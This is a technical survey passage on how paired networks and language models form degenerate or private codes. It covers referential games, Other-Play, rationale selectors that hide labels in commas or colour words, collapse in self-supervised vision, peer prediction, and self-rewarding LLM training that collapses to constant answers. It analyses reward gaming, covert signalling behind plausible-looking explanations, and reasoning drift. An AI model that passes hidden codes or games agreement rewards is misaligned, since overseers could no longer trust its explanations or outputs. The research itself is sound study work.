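Mahaut and colleagues also give an example of a feature that agents could keep using with any partner. They looked for recurring features in the messages of a pair with different vision networks. The photographs closest to one feature showed black dogs of several breeds on white backgrounds, and the researchers take such groups as evidence of high-level concepts. But in a collection of scenes without dogs, the photographs closest to the same feature mostly showed dark things against white backgrounds, such as killer whales or people in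 black clothing.

Practically any vision network can detect a dark object on a pale background. Turning the pictures grey, which would preserve this contrast, reduced success much less than blurring them did. The effect of blurring suggests that the messages relied on finer detail as well as this contrast.

### Zero-shot coordination

In all these methods, agents that will later work together can still influence each other during training, directly or through neighbours. Zero-shot coordination removes that influence. Designers agree on a training method, train their agents separately, and then test them together with no chance to adapt.

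*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with ten levers. Two agents each choose a lever and receive its reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine and receive 1. But agents from different training runs will usually have settled on different levers, and strangers who each pick one of the nine at random receive only 1/9, or about 0.11, on average. Strangers should both choose the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one whose reward is unique.

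Other-Play builds this reasoning into training. Ordinary self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂), the average reward when agent 1 uses strategy π₁ and agent 2 uses π₂. Other-Play maximises

average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

where φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, such as a reshuffling of the nine equal levers. A strategy that depends on arbitrary labels fails under most relabellings.

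For the two pairs with opposite codes, φ swaps A and B half the time. Each pair's training score falls from 100% to 50%, and no other one-symbol code does better. Other-Play therefore can't create a code out of interchangeable symbols, because something has to make one code better than its mirror image. For example, if sending B is penalized more than sending A and vehicles are rarer than animals, using B for vehicles gives the code with the lower average penalty, and independent designers could all arrive at it.

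Hu and colleagues tested Other-Play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and give hints about colour or number. Permuting the colours leaves the game unchanged, so the researchers used these permutations as φ. They also tried an extra training task in which the agent predicts whether each of its own cards is playable.

| Training | Self-play | Cross-play |
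|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 24.0 | 2.5 |
| With Other-Play | 23.9 | 15.3 |
| With the prediction task | 24.1 | 17.7 |
| With both | 24.1 | 22.1 |

The self-play scores are almost identical, so they would not have revealed the difference. The prediction task alone helped slightly more than Other-Play alone. The prediction task gives all agents the same reason to pay attention to the cards, whatever conventions their partners use.

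Training a population did not produce high cross-play in Hanabi. Hu and colleagues say this is unsurprising in hindsight, because the same approach would fail in the lever game. One population can settle on the third lever and another on the seventh.

Other-Play doesn't remove every private convention. One agent used a hint of *any* colour to tell its partner to play the fifth card, and permuting the colours has no effect on that rule.

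Twenty people from a board-game club also played with two of the agents. They averaged 15.8 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.2 with an agent trained by ordinary self-play. The self-play agent had scored 21.0 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point. Good cross-play between agents trained by the same method is therefore weak evidence that an outsider will understand their code.

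Cross-play scores between training runs of one program seem to be a fair guide to scores between different implementations of the same method. Wolski and colleagues built 11 working versions of Other-Play with different network designs and training settings, and had them play a cooperative game. The average cross-play score was 4.89 between agents of the same version and 4.85 between agents of different versions. A designer can therefore probably run a cross-play test by training the same program several times and pairing agents from different runs, although the study covered only one game and one method.

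Strangers choosing among the levers can coordinate on the one that pays 0.9 because it is distinctive, even though it pays slightly less than the others. Degenerate agreement may arise in the same way. Agents may coordinate on brightness because it is easy to single out, even if the designer wanted them to learn about animals.

### Human language as the partner

Human language already links words to things, so agents that have to use it can't choose their labels freely. The usual method mixes the game with supervised training on descriptions that people have written:

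total loss = game loss + λ × average of −log P(human description | picture)

Here P is the probability that the sender assigns to the human description, and λ sets its weight. If the sender starts calling cats "dogs", the second term grows, even if the receiver has learned the same swap.

When supervision stops, λ is zero and the swap is not penalized. Language drift is a gradual shift in a model's wording or meanings away from ordinary human use. A penalty for unnatural sentences would not be enough to prevent this drift, because "a dog asleep on a sofa" is a natural sentence even when the picture shows a cat. The supervised data have to connect words to pictures as well as to other words.

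*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) describes the same problem in single language models. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on problems whose final answers a program can check. Supervised training on worked solutions penalises unusual wording in the reasoning, but RLVR puts no pressure on the reasoning to remain ordinary English because it checks only the answer. In a small Llama model trained on school mathematics problems, both the style of the reasoning and the meaning of its terms drifted. The reasoning is like a message between two agents because only the outcome earns a reward.

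Training with changing partners can be combined with human language. Gupta, Lanctot and Lazaridou (2021), in *Dynamic population-based meta-learning for multi-agent communication with natural language*, argue that a fixed population produces codes that work with new agents in simple languages but fail with people. They instead built up the population step by step during training. In two referential games, their agents did better than agents trained with earlier methods, both with familiar partners and with humans.

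### Language models in referential games

Language models start with a human language, so the question is how they change it when they play repeatedly. When people play repeatedly, they quickly shorten their descriptions. A player might first describe an abstract shape as "the one that looks like someone skating with their arms out" and soon say only "the skater". This is also co-adaptation, but the short name comes from a description the partner understood.

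*Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) tests for this with sets of four related words, using each word as the target six times. As people play such games, their messages get shorter and they succeed more often. Models generally need special training to do the same. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) reports that a model trained for both success and short messages shortened its messages by 41% over a game about photographs, while its human partners' success rose by 16%.

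*Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) found that models succeeded in these games without forming agreements specific to their partner, and suggested that training only for success may be the cause. By the second mention, people had shortened their descriptions, but the models had barely done so.

Results for mixed pairs conflict. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) reports that people and models each form conventions, but not with each other. It also describes a second 2026 study, in which pairs of models formed no conventions and became less accurate over the rounds. By contrast, *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment with artificial vocabularies in which mixed play led to more human-like conventions. The results may differ because players with an invented vocabulary have no established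 habits to give up.

Training with a human partner discourages a private code, but it doesn't rule out a shortcut. A sender could describe the eight pictures as "very dark", "dark", "light" and "very light", and a person would win 93% of rounds with those messages. The sender would still convey nothing about animals or vehicles, although the designer could now see this by reading the messages.

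## Pairs in which one network selects text for another to classify

Selective rationalisation also relies on messages that people can read, in this case to explain a text classifier's decisions. One network, the selector, picks a few words from a text. Another, the predictor, sees only those words and classifies the text, for example as a positive or negative review. The designer presents the selected words, known as the rationale, as the reason for the decision. However, the two networks can still use these readable words as a private code.

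### A message cut out of the input

Tao Lei, Regina Barzilay and Tommi Jaakkola introduced this game in 2016. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) describes a selector that gives each word a probability of belonging to the rationale. A random draw from these probabilities decides which words the predictor sees. The predictor learns to give the correct label from those words, and the selector learns to pick words that help it do so. Training usually penalizes selections that are broken into many pieces or too long, since without a length penalty the selector could pass on the whole text.

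This setup is a signalling game with the selector as sender and the predictor as receiver. The selected words are the message, and both networks succeed when the predictor's label is correct. The selector can't invent symbols because its message must come from the input.

The selecting network can still use a code under that restriction. There are about 14.6 million ways to select 20 words in three separate pieces from a 100-word review, and a code for "positive" and "negative" needs only two.

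The reward differs from that of a referential game because the pair can't succeed without information about the label. A pair with a private code may have learned to classify reviews very well, but it hasn't learned to select the words that justify the classification, which is what the designer wanted to see.

### Commas and full stops

*A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple example of such a code, in which the selector picks a single comma from every text in one class and a single full stop from every text in the other.

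Suppose that commas stand for negative reviews and periods for positive ones, and a beer review reads "Murky brown, with no head." The selector reads the whole review, classifies it as negative, and selects the comma. The predictor receives only the comma and answers "negative". If every review contains both punctuation marks and the selector always classifies correctly, the pair achieves 100% accuracy with the shortest possible selections. But the comma doesn't explain why the review is negative, and the predictor never receives the actual complaint.

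The selected words don't have to be the same each time. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the selector picks the first word of every negative text and the last word of every positive one, so the predictor only has to detect the word's position.

*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) gives a definition that captures the problem. A selector has no label leakage if

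p(label | selected words) = p(label | selected words, and the selector chose them)

The left side describes texts in general. If half of all reviews are positive and all contain commas, then a comma leaves the probability of "positive" at 50%. But if the selector chooses a comma only when the review is negative, then knowing that it chose one lowers the probability to zero, so the information comes from the selector's choice.

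Penalising long selections can make this worse. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) prove in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that if the input fully determines the label, a selector can encode the label by selecting at most one feature. With ten classes, for example, the selector needs only ten positions to choose from. If the penalty grows with the number of selected features, this code scores better than a selection of several relevant words.

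### Evidence from trained pairs

Yu and colleagues looked for such a code in a pair trained with the 2016 method. They used the parts of online beer reviews that describe the beer's appearance, and penalised selections that contained more than 20% of the words or were split into more than three pieces. On held-out reviews, the pair was right 76.4% of the time, compared with 82.3% for a classifier that saw the full text.

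The selector tended to pick colour words such as "yellow". From a review that praised a beer's "huge tan head" and "thick lacing", it selected only "dark-brown/black color". Most of the reviews begin with the colour, so a colour word is nearly always available. Yu and colleagues suggest that the selector can use one group of colours for positive reviews and another for negative ones. Their own method selected "huge tan" and "thick lacing" from the same review, and was right 80.4% of the time overall.

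They describe the colour words as a clue, which seems right, because drinkers may prefer dark beers, and "dark-brown" would then be real evidence. The loss of accuracy doesn't prove that there is a code either, because a selector can choose weak evidence without using one. A more direct check would compare the share of negative reviews among all those that mention yellow with the share among those where the selector picked "yellow". A large difference would indicate a code.

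Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, checked whether the positions of the selected words carry information by training a separate classifier to predict a pair's decision from the positions alone. The table compares pairs whose networks were trained together by the 2016 method with FRESH, a system that trains the selector before the predictor.

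| Texts | Guessing | Networks trained together | Networks trained separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from film reviews | 50% | 60% | 52% |
| Whole film reviews | 50% | 69% | 54% |
| News stories, four topics | 25% | 41% | 35% |
| Electronics reviews | 50% | 61% | 58% |
| Medical trial reports | 33% | 33% | 39% |

In four of the five data sets, positions revealed more about the decision when the networks had trained together. The last column is a baseline because a selector that trains first can't adapt to the predictor. Its positions probably reveal something because the evidence for different classes tends to appear in different places. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that the test doesn't prove any predictor used the positions.

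### Checking the words left behind

With the punctuation code, all the real evidence stays in the unselected text. Yu and colleagues therefore add a third network, the complement predictor, which tries to classify the review from the unselected words. They train the selector to help the first predictor and hinder the second. The aim is to satisfy

H(label | unselected words) ≥ H(label | selected words) + h

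where H is the remaining uncertainty about the label and h is a margin set by the designer. A selector that picks only commas fails this condition.

Another selector in the same study first predicts the label from the full text, then uses this prediction when choosing words. This addresses a different weakness, in which the selector picks poor evidence because it chooses words before determining which label they should support. The table shows accuracy on beer appearance, with selections averaging about eight words.

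| How the words were chosen | Accuracy from selected words | Accuracy from unselected words |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 74.3% | 83.1% |
| Standard selector | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| Standard selector with complement predictor | 82.9% | 73.2% |
| Selector that predicts the label first | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| Label-first selector with complement predictor | 85.3% | 73.6% |

The label-first selector lost almost no accuracy compared with a classifier that read the full text, which was right 87.1% of the time. But it left more evidence in the unselected text than random selection did, which is hard to explain unless its selections encoded the label. A selector that has already predicted the label only needs a way to pass it to the classifier. Predicting the label first therefore doesn't prevent such a code, and Yu and colleagues warn that it makes the problem worse.

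The complement predictor corrected most of this. For the standard selector, however, it reduced the accuracy of classification from the unselected words by only 1.4 percentage points. A selector limited to eight words may be unable to remove all the evidence when a reviewer repeats an opinion.

The selector and predictor could also use a code that the complement predictor can't detect. The selector could pass on "pretty gross" and "no lacing" together with a comma, and the predictor could classify from the comma alone. The unselected text would then be uninformative and the selection would look convincing, even though the predictor had ignored both phrases.

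### Competing selectors

Chang and colleagues make two selectors compete to produce convincing evidence for a label. For the label "negative", one selector picks words from negative reviews, and the other picks words from positive reviews that could pass as evidence for "negative". A third network, the discriminator, predicts which kind of review the words came from. The first selector is trained to help the discriminator predict correctly, and the second is trained to mislead it.

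If the first selector always picks a comma, the opposing selector can do the same, since positive reviews contain commas too. The discriminator then has nothing to go on. In general, the opposing selector's best strategy is to pick word i with frequency

min(frequency with which the first selector picks i, frequency of i in positive reviews)

Suppose "gross" appears in 20% of negative reviews and 2% of positive ones. If the first selector picks it whenever it appears in a negative review, the opposing selector can do the same in only 2% of positive reviews. The first selector therefore benefits from picking words that are much more common in its own class, and gains nothing from picking punctuation that is equally common in both.

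Chang and colleagues conclude that their method will not produce codes like the punctuation one. Their proof assumes that words appear independently within each class and that the selectors choose each word independently. Real sentences break the first assumption, and a selector that reads the whole text can easily break the second. The method also accepts any word that is more common in one class. If reviewers in a data set dislike yellow beers, "yellow" will count as good evidence even when a review's complaint is about the foam.

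### A shared encoder and a slower predictor

In *FR*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022) let the selector and predictor share an encoder, the part of the network that turns words into vectors. Each keeps only a small final layer of its own. Sharing may seem an odd remedy, because in referential games a shared vision network made it easier for pairs to communicate about noise.

The reasoning is that the shared encoder also processes the full text. According to the proof, an ideal encoder treats an uninformative word as if it weren't there, so it gives a comma and a full stop the same representation, and the predictor can't tell them apart.

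One step of the proof looks weak because different selections can produce the same prediction. The step relies on the inference that if adding an uninformative word leaves the prediction unchanged, the selector must still be choosing the same words from the rest of the text. With the punctuation code, for instance, the selector can choose any comma in the review without changing the prediction. Sharing therefore doesn't rule out the code, though it may make the code harder to learn.

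Sharing an encoder usually helps. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two designs on beer reviews using the F1 score, which measures how well the selected words match those that people marked as evidence. The shared encoder scored higher in seven of nine settings. When the selectors picked about 20% of the words, it raised the score for appearance from 72 to 80 but lowered the score for palate from 59 to 52.

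Liu, Wang and colleagues also found that the predictor learns faster than the selector. Early in training, the selector picks mostly arbitrary words. A fast predictor may learn to classify texts from accidental patterns in these selections, and the selector then learns to repeat whatever the predictor responds to. Results were best when the predictor's learning rate was about a fifth of the selector's.

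Lowering the predictor's learning rate gives the selector time to find better words before the two networks settle on a code, much as early stopping helped receivers that overfitted. An established punctuation code earns the same reward at any learning rate, so a lower rate only makes the code less likely to develop. The rate also needs careful tuning.

### Random words in the message

*Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection* (Storek, Subbiah and McKeown, 2023) replaces some of the selected words with random ones during training, before the predictor receives them. The method is most likely to replace words that are common throughout the collection, such as "the". A predictor that relies on a comma will often receive an unrelated word instead.

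The pairs were trained on 40,000 film reviews and tested on 2,000 others in which people had marked the evidence. The selector was based on BERT, a pretrained language network. Its weights stayed fixed in one version and could change during the game in the other.

| Selector's BERT weights | Noise in training | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | No | 85.0% | 30.0 |
| Fixed | Yes | 85.8% | 30.5 |
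| Trainable | No | 82.4% | 27.6 |
| Trainable | Yes | 87.9% | 33.3 |

The trainable selector, which could learn more, gave worse results on both measures without noise but the best results with it. We would expect this if the selector had been using its extra capacity for a code that the noise disrupted.

The noise mainly blocks codes made of common words. A code based on colours could survive because colour words are more distinctive, and a code based on position could survive because a random word occupies the same place as the word it replaces. The selector could also repeat its signal. If each comma had a 30% chance of replacement, at least one of three selected commas would remain 97% of the time.

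The method also had drawbacks. Accuracy on a fact-checking task fell from 82% to 78%, and the trained selector sometimes left out ordinary words like "film" that people had marked as part of the evidence. Storek and colleagues had to use different amounts of noise for different tasks, and too much made the results worse.

### What a capable selector can still hide

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a code is as reasonable a solution for the networks as any other unless training explicitly rules it out, and that the number of possible codes is unlimited. The selector could encode the label in the number of capital letters or the distance between dashes. It could also pick evidence for every class but one, with the predictor treating a lack of evidence as a sign of the remaining class.

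They also describe a failure that involves no strange words. In their example, a reviewer calls a film about the history of Iran interesting and is "only disappointed" that it is so short. Suppose the selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews. It decides that this review is negative but sends the predictor the word "disappointed", perhaps because the designer also trained it to imitate human explanations. The predictor then answers "negative". The reason looks sensible to a user, but replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would have reversed the decision.

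The selector makes a hidden prediction before it selects text, and the classifier then makes a second one, so the system makes two predictions where its designer expects one. Any selector that has access to the whole text and learns from the label could work this way, and a more capable selector can make the hidden prediction more accurately.

Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order. The predictor first classifies the full text. The selector then looks for words that lead the same predictor to the same answer, and the system verifies this. The selector can no longer influence the decision, so a private code has no purpose. However, the designer loses the guarantee that the unselected words played no part, so the selected words support the decision but may not have caused it.

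### Correlations that the selector creates

The codes described so far could arise in a data set with no misleading patterns of its own. Liu, Niu and colleagues explain that a full stop may be unrelated to the label in the original reviews but can become related to it among the examples that the selector passes on.

Suppose there are 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, all containing full stops. By chance, an untrained selector picks a full stop from 60 of the positive reviews and 40 of the negative ones. A predictor that answers "positive" when it sees a full stop, and "negative" otherwise, is right 60% of the time. The selector then improves the score by picking full stops from more positive reviews and fewer negative ones, and the pair can eventually reach 100%.

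To test for this, the researchers trained a selector to pick about 10% of the words, with no reward for accuracy. They then trained a predictor on these more or less random selections from reviews of beer aroma. Its accuracy on the training reviews was about 95%, close to that of a predictor trained on full texts. The full-text predictor was right only about 58% of the time on the same selections. The researchers concluded that the selections contained little real sentiment and that the predictor trained on them had learned from trivial patterns.

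These numbers are weaker evidence than they look. The first predictor did much worse on new reviews, so it may have memorised fragments of the training set. The 58% may also understate how much sentiment the fragments contain, because the second predictor had only seen complete texts. In Yu and colleagues' experiment on beer appearance, a classifier trained on a random 10% of the words was right 66% of the time. The first predictor's result still shows that a predictor can score very well in training on almost meaningless selections, which is enough to push the selector towards choosing the wrong text.

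A second experiment tests jointly trained pairs more directly by having another network, the attacker, select words from a review to make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor has learned that a full stop means "positive", the attacker can pick a full stop from a negative review. These attacks succeeded very often against standard pairs.

Liu, Niu and colleagues used the attack as a remedy by training the predictor to give each class a probability of 50% when given the attacker's words. Attacks then succeeded only about half the time. The F1 score rose in all nine beer settings, with the largest gain from 49 to 58. Adding the method to the shared encoder also raised the score, from 51 to 58 on appearance. They ran the text experiments from a single random starting point, so some of the smaller gains could be due to chance.

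This remedy blocks any code whose symbols also occur in the other class, provided the attacker finds them. Mixed reviews are a problem, because the attacker may pick a real complaint from a positive review and the predictor will learn to discount it. The researchers argue that the damage is limited. If a phrase reaches the predictor half the time as real evidence (target 100%) and half the time as an attack (target 50%), the predictor will settle at 75% and still give the right answer.

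### Information in the gaps

*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) found a related failure in data other than text. It examined "switch" features, which determine how the other features affect the outcome. For example, a café's profits might depend on sales of hot chocolate in cold weather and iced tea in warm weather, which would make temperature relevant every day.

Many systems replace unselected features with zero. The selector can therefore, for example, leave out the temperature on every warm day, and the predictor can treat the zero as "warm". The pair loses no accuracy, but its explanations omit the temperature about half the time.

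Jethani and colleagues generated data with 11 features, one of which was a switch that divided the examples into two equal halves. Of two older systems that train the networks together, INVASE identified the switch as important in only about 51% of cases and L2X in only about 58%. REAL-x, the remedy they proposed, identified the switch every time. It first trains the predictor on randomly chosen features, then trains the selector, so the predictor cannot learn the selector's code. The drawback is that the predictor must handle every possible combination of missing features.

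*Hide&Seek* keeps joint training but fills the gaps with random values from each feature's usual range. The predictor can no longer tell a missing temperature from a real one, and it will often infer the wrong weather unless the selector includes the true value. In the typical run, this system also identified the switch in 100% of cases. It was less precise on credit-card data with strongly related features, where 28% to 39% of the features it selected in the switch tests were irrelevant.

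Ellinson and colleagues did not test the method on text, where it would be harder to apply. Random words around a selected phrase rarely make a sentence, so the predictor might tell the selected words from the random ones because the selected words fit together.

Random replacement could also let the selector signal the label through an irrelevant feature. Suppose the feature is positive half the time. When the label is "yes", the selector keeps the feature if it is positive and otherwise lets a random value replace it, so the predictor sees a positive value 75% of the time. When the label is "no", the selector does the reverse. The predictor can then get the label right 75% of the time from this feature alone. The trained pairs don't seem to have done this in the tests with 11 independent features, where typically at most 4% of the features they selected were irrelevant.

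## Networks and language models rewarded only for agreeing

Some networks and language models learn without messages or correct answers. They are rewarded whenever their outputs match, whereas a selector and predictor have to get the label right. Two networks that output 7 for every picture therefore earn the maximum reward, although a constant protocol does no better than chance in a referential game.

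### Neighbouring patches

In *A Self-Organizing Neural Network That Discovers Surfaces in Random-Dot Stereograms* (1992), Becker and Hinton trained networks to agree with each other so that they could learn without a teacher. A random-dot stereogram is a pair of images of random dots, one image for each eye. Dots shift slightly between the two images, and the size of the shift depends on the depth of the surface. Each small network, or module, received a patch of the left image and the matching patch of the right one. Its neighbour received the adjacent patches. Because the surface was curved but continuous, adjacent patches had similar depths, and training pushed the two modules' outputs to agree.

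The obvious penalty is the squared difference between the outputs, a and b. But Becker and Hinton, in *Learning to Make Coherent Predictions in Domains with Discontinuities*, explain that this usually makes both modules produce the same constant. They instead rewarded outputs that agree closely relative to how much they vary. The measure is a ratio of variances:

I = ½ log( V(a + b) / V(a − b) )

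Here V is the variance over the training examples. If a and b are the same Gaussian signal with independent Gaussian noise added to each, I is the mutual information between the signal and the average of the two outputs. For example, if the signal has variance 1 and each module's noise has variance 0.1, the ratio is 4.2/0.2 = 21, and I is about 2.2 bits. Shrinking both outputs to a hundredth of their size would cut the squared difference to a ten-thousandth of its value but leave the ratio at 21, so moving the outputs towards a constant in this way does not increase I.

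The modules learned to detect depth accurately, partly because depth was the only property that neighbouring patches in the data had in common. In ordinary photographs, neighbouring patches also share lighting and colour, so the same measure would reward modules for detecting those.

A network trained to agree can learn a quite precise rule. In one version, a further layer predicted the depth of a patch from two neighbours on each side. It learned the weights −0.147, 0.675, 0.656 and −0.131, close to the ideal weights for those surfaces, which are −0.167, 0.667, 0.667 and −0.167.

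For surfaces with sudden breaks, Becker and Hinton trained several competing predictors on depth estimates that no longer changed. They could then safely minimize the squared difference between the predictions and the estimates, because training could no longer make all the estimates the same.

### Keeping image networks from constant outputs

Vision networks trained to match two views of a picture can give every picture the same output, which researchers call collapse. One remedy is to add negative examples, which in SimCLR are other pictures that act as distractors. A constant output then does no better than guessing, but a hash of the picture still works. This is why the agent pairs that Dessì and colleagues trained on identical pictures could communicate about noise.

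Other methods, such as BYOL and SimSiam, work without negative examples. They use a stop-gradient, so each update treats one network's output as a fixed target and adjusts only the other side. They also add a small network that predicts the target from the other output.

An example in which each view of a picture gives a single number shows why both parts matter. Suppose that number is the sum of a shared value with variance s and independent noise with variance n, and each network multiplies its number by the same weight w.

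- With the ordinary squared difference, the average penalty is 2nw², which is smallest when w is zero. Both outputs are then constant.
- With a stop-gradient alone, the slope of the penalty is 2nw, half the ordinary slope. The weight still shrinks to zero, but more slowly.
- If the extra network multiplies the first output by p, the slope becomes 2pw(p(s + n) − s). At the best value of p, which is s/(s + n), the slope is zero and nothing pushes w to shrink.

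This method's reward still gives a constant output a perfect score. The method works because training doesn't lead to a constant output.

A third approach, used by VICReg, another method without negative examples, is to penalise outputs that vary too little. VICReg adds a penalty for each number in the output whose standard deviation across a batch of pictures falls below a set value. A network could avoid this penalty by filling its output with copies of one number that varies between pictures, so VICReg also penalises correlations between the numbers. A network can still meet both conditions by outputting low-level measurements, such as average brightness and average redness, scaled and with their correlations removed.

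All these remedies control how the outputs spread over the pictures or how they change in training, not what the outputs mean. In the one-number example, the number could measure brightness or how much a picture resembles an animal. If brightness is more stable between the two views, the penalty favours brightness. The views therefore have to be chosen to remove this shortcut, which is why Tian, Sun and colleagues, in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, recommend views that share as little information as possible beyond what the task needs.

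### Paying raters who agree

Economists have studied the same problem in people. Peer prediction is designed for cases where nobody can check every answer. It pays raters based on how their reports compare with those of other raters. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, give the example of students grading each other's essays. The simplest scheme pays a student whenever another student gives the same grade. If everyone always answers "good", they all receive the full payment without reading anything.

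A better scheme is the multi-task rule, which Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh introduced in 2013 and others later extended:

reward = agreement on the same item − agreement across different items

Suppose half the essays are good and half are bad, and students who read them make independent mistakes. The table compares three strategies when all students use the same one.

| Strategy | Agreement on the same essay | Agreement across different essays | Reward |
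|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "good" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Read the essay and be right 80% of the time | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Answer "good" if the number of words is even | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

The 68% is the chance that two honest students are both right (64%) or both wrong (4%). Under the multi-task rule, a constant answer earns no reward, as intended, but students who use word counts earn a reward almost three times as large as honest students do.

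Students with perfect judgement would also earn 0.50, no more than with the word-count strategy. The surface feature doesn't have to split the essays in half. If all students use a feature that puts a share p of the essays in one group, each earns 2p(1 − p), which is more than 0.18 whenever p is between 10% and 90%. The presence of a spelling mistake would often give a split in that range.

Gao and colleagues prove that this weakness is general. For any scheme that has no access to correct answers and works without advance knowledge of how the raters' observations are distributed, there are situations in which honest reporting is not the best outcome for all raters. The proof considers two kinds of observation that the scheme could elicit, one of which is rewarded at least as well as the other. Nothing in the scheme identifies which one the designer wants, so the better-rewarded one may be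 the irrelevant one. If the useful observation also takes effort and the irrelevant one takes none, there are situations in which every rater is strictly better off reporting the irrelevant one.

Raters can coordinate on something as simple as an essay's length or formatting. Gao and colleagues point out that raters could even hash an item's description to get an evenly distributed signal. It is less clear whether people do this. Of the experiments they review, several found honest reports and one found that participants colluded on uninformative answers.

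They propose comparing some of the reports with trusted grades, for instance from a teaching assistant, and paying a fixed amount for the rest. They prove that, for all the peer-prediction schemes they examine, this needs no more checking than combining the same checks with peer prediction.

For example, suppose the trusted grades are right 90% of the time and the effort of reading an essay is equivalent to losing 0.06 in reward. If the checks also subtract chance agreement, an honest student earns 0.24 on average for a checked essay, and a student who counts words earns 0. If unchecked essays earn a fixed reward, checking 25% of all essays is enough to make honest reading worthwhile. If unchecked essays are rewarded by the multi-task rule, the teacher has to check at least 68% to make honest grading as rewarding as counting words for every student.

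For a neural network, the equivalent of effort is the training it takes to learn a feature. Average brightness takes much less than "animal".

### Language models that reward their own majority

Researchers also use agreement to train language models on problems without supplied answers. They first fine-tuned models on their own majority answers, typically for one or a few rounds. In 2025, several groups began using agreement with the majority answer as a continuing reward for reinforcement learning. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, write 32 solutions to each problem. They treated the most common final answer as correct and gave each solution a reward of 1 if it matched that answer and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning then made the rewarded solutions more likely. Test-time reinforcement learning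 (TTRL), a very similar method from the same year, trains on the test problems themselves. Both methods reward agreement between samples from one model, not between two networks.

Rewarding a model for giving the most common answer among its own solutions can work because correct solutions all lead to the same answer, while mistakes often lead to different ones. If a model is right 40% of the time and no single wrong answer comes up more than 5% of the time, the most common answer among 32 solutions is almost always right. Rewarding that answer then has nearly the same effect as rewarding the correct one.

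Shafayat and colleagues trained the model on three sets of problems and tested it on other competition problems. Early in training, its accuracy peaked at about double its starting level. On two of the training sets, its peak matched the performance from training with correct answers. On DAPO, a harder set of about 17,400 problems, it reached 75% of the final performance from training with correct answers.

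Accuracy on DAPO peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply. The model's reward jumped at the same time because its solutions agreed almost perfectly. It was writing essentially random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. This also happened on one of the easier sets when training ran for more than two passes through the data.

A model that answers 12 to every question always agrees with itself. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this constant protocol is optimal for the reward they used.

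*Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a milder form of the failure, in which a model trained on majority votes learns to put a wrong but consistent answer in the box reserved for the final result, while its reasoning stays mostly structured. Its scores on programming and general knowledge were similar before and after the collapse, but models rewarded for confidence got worse on those tasks too. Shafayat and colleagues saw random text instead, perhaps because the two groups differed in how long they kept training after the collapse.

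### Why different questions get the same answer

For a single question, *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that a reward for matching the model's likeliest answer drives the probability of that answer to 1, whether or not it is right. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, extend this result to other rewards that a model computes from its own outputs, such as its confidence. All of these rewards sharpen preferences the model already has. In their experiments, accuracy rose and then fell with every method, and the timing depended more on the model's initial knowledge than on the details of the method.

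But sharpening alone would leave each question with its own answer. It doesn't explain why a model would give the same answer to all of them, or why the number of questions matters. He et al. found that training on 128 or fewer problems was stable, while training on 512 or more led to collapse.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains both with a simplified model. There are N questions, each with the answer "plus" or "minus". The log-odds of "plus" on question i are

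zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

where uᵢ belongs to that question alone, v is shared by all questions, and λ is the strength of the shared part. In a language model, v could stand for a general preference for a certain number or format.

With three samples per question, the average push on a question's log-odds is F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1), where p is its probability of "plus". This push favours whichever answer is already more likely. With N questions, each supplies 1/N of the training signal, so its own parameter changes more slowly as N grows. The shared parameter receives the signal from all the questions, so the speed at which it changes doesn't depend on N.

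If half of the questions lean each way, their pushes on v cancel. But a small chance imbalance grows while the questions are still undecided, meaning p is between 21% and 79%. Sharpening eventually takes each question out of this range, but it takes longer with more questions, so the imbalance has more time to grow. If it grows enough, it flips the questions that leaned the other way, and every question ends up with the same answer.

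In Ding's simulations, collapse occurred once this quantity passed about 2.6:

λ² × N × log( F\* / F(a) )

F\* is the largest possible push, about 0.096, and F(a) is the push at the start of training. If λ is 0.1 and the model initially gives its preferred answers a probability of 62%, the critical number is about 500 questions. At 73%, it is about 4,500, and above 79%, this simplified model never collapses.

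Ding also trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Changing its output layer to remove the shared direction prevented the collapse entirely, and restoring that direction brought the collapse back. Questions also influenced each other in a larger model. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, trained a language model to agree with itself on 64 multiple-choice questions with ten options each, and the model ended up choosing the same letter for most of them.

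The theory also fits a result from Shafayat and colleagues, who trained a model on a test set of only 30 problems. The model stopped varying its answer to nearly every problem but stayed accurate, so it must have given different answers to different problems. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that with so few problems, the model quickly reaches a stable majority answer on each, after which changing its answers would not increase its reward.

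### Remedies for the collapse

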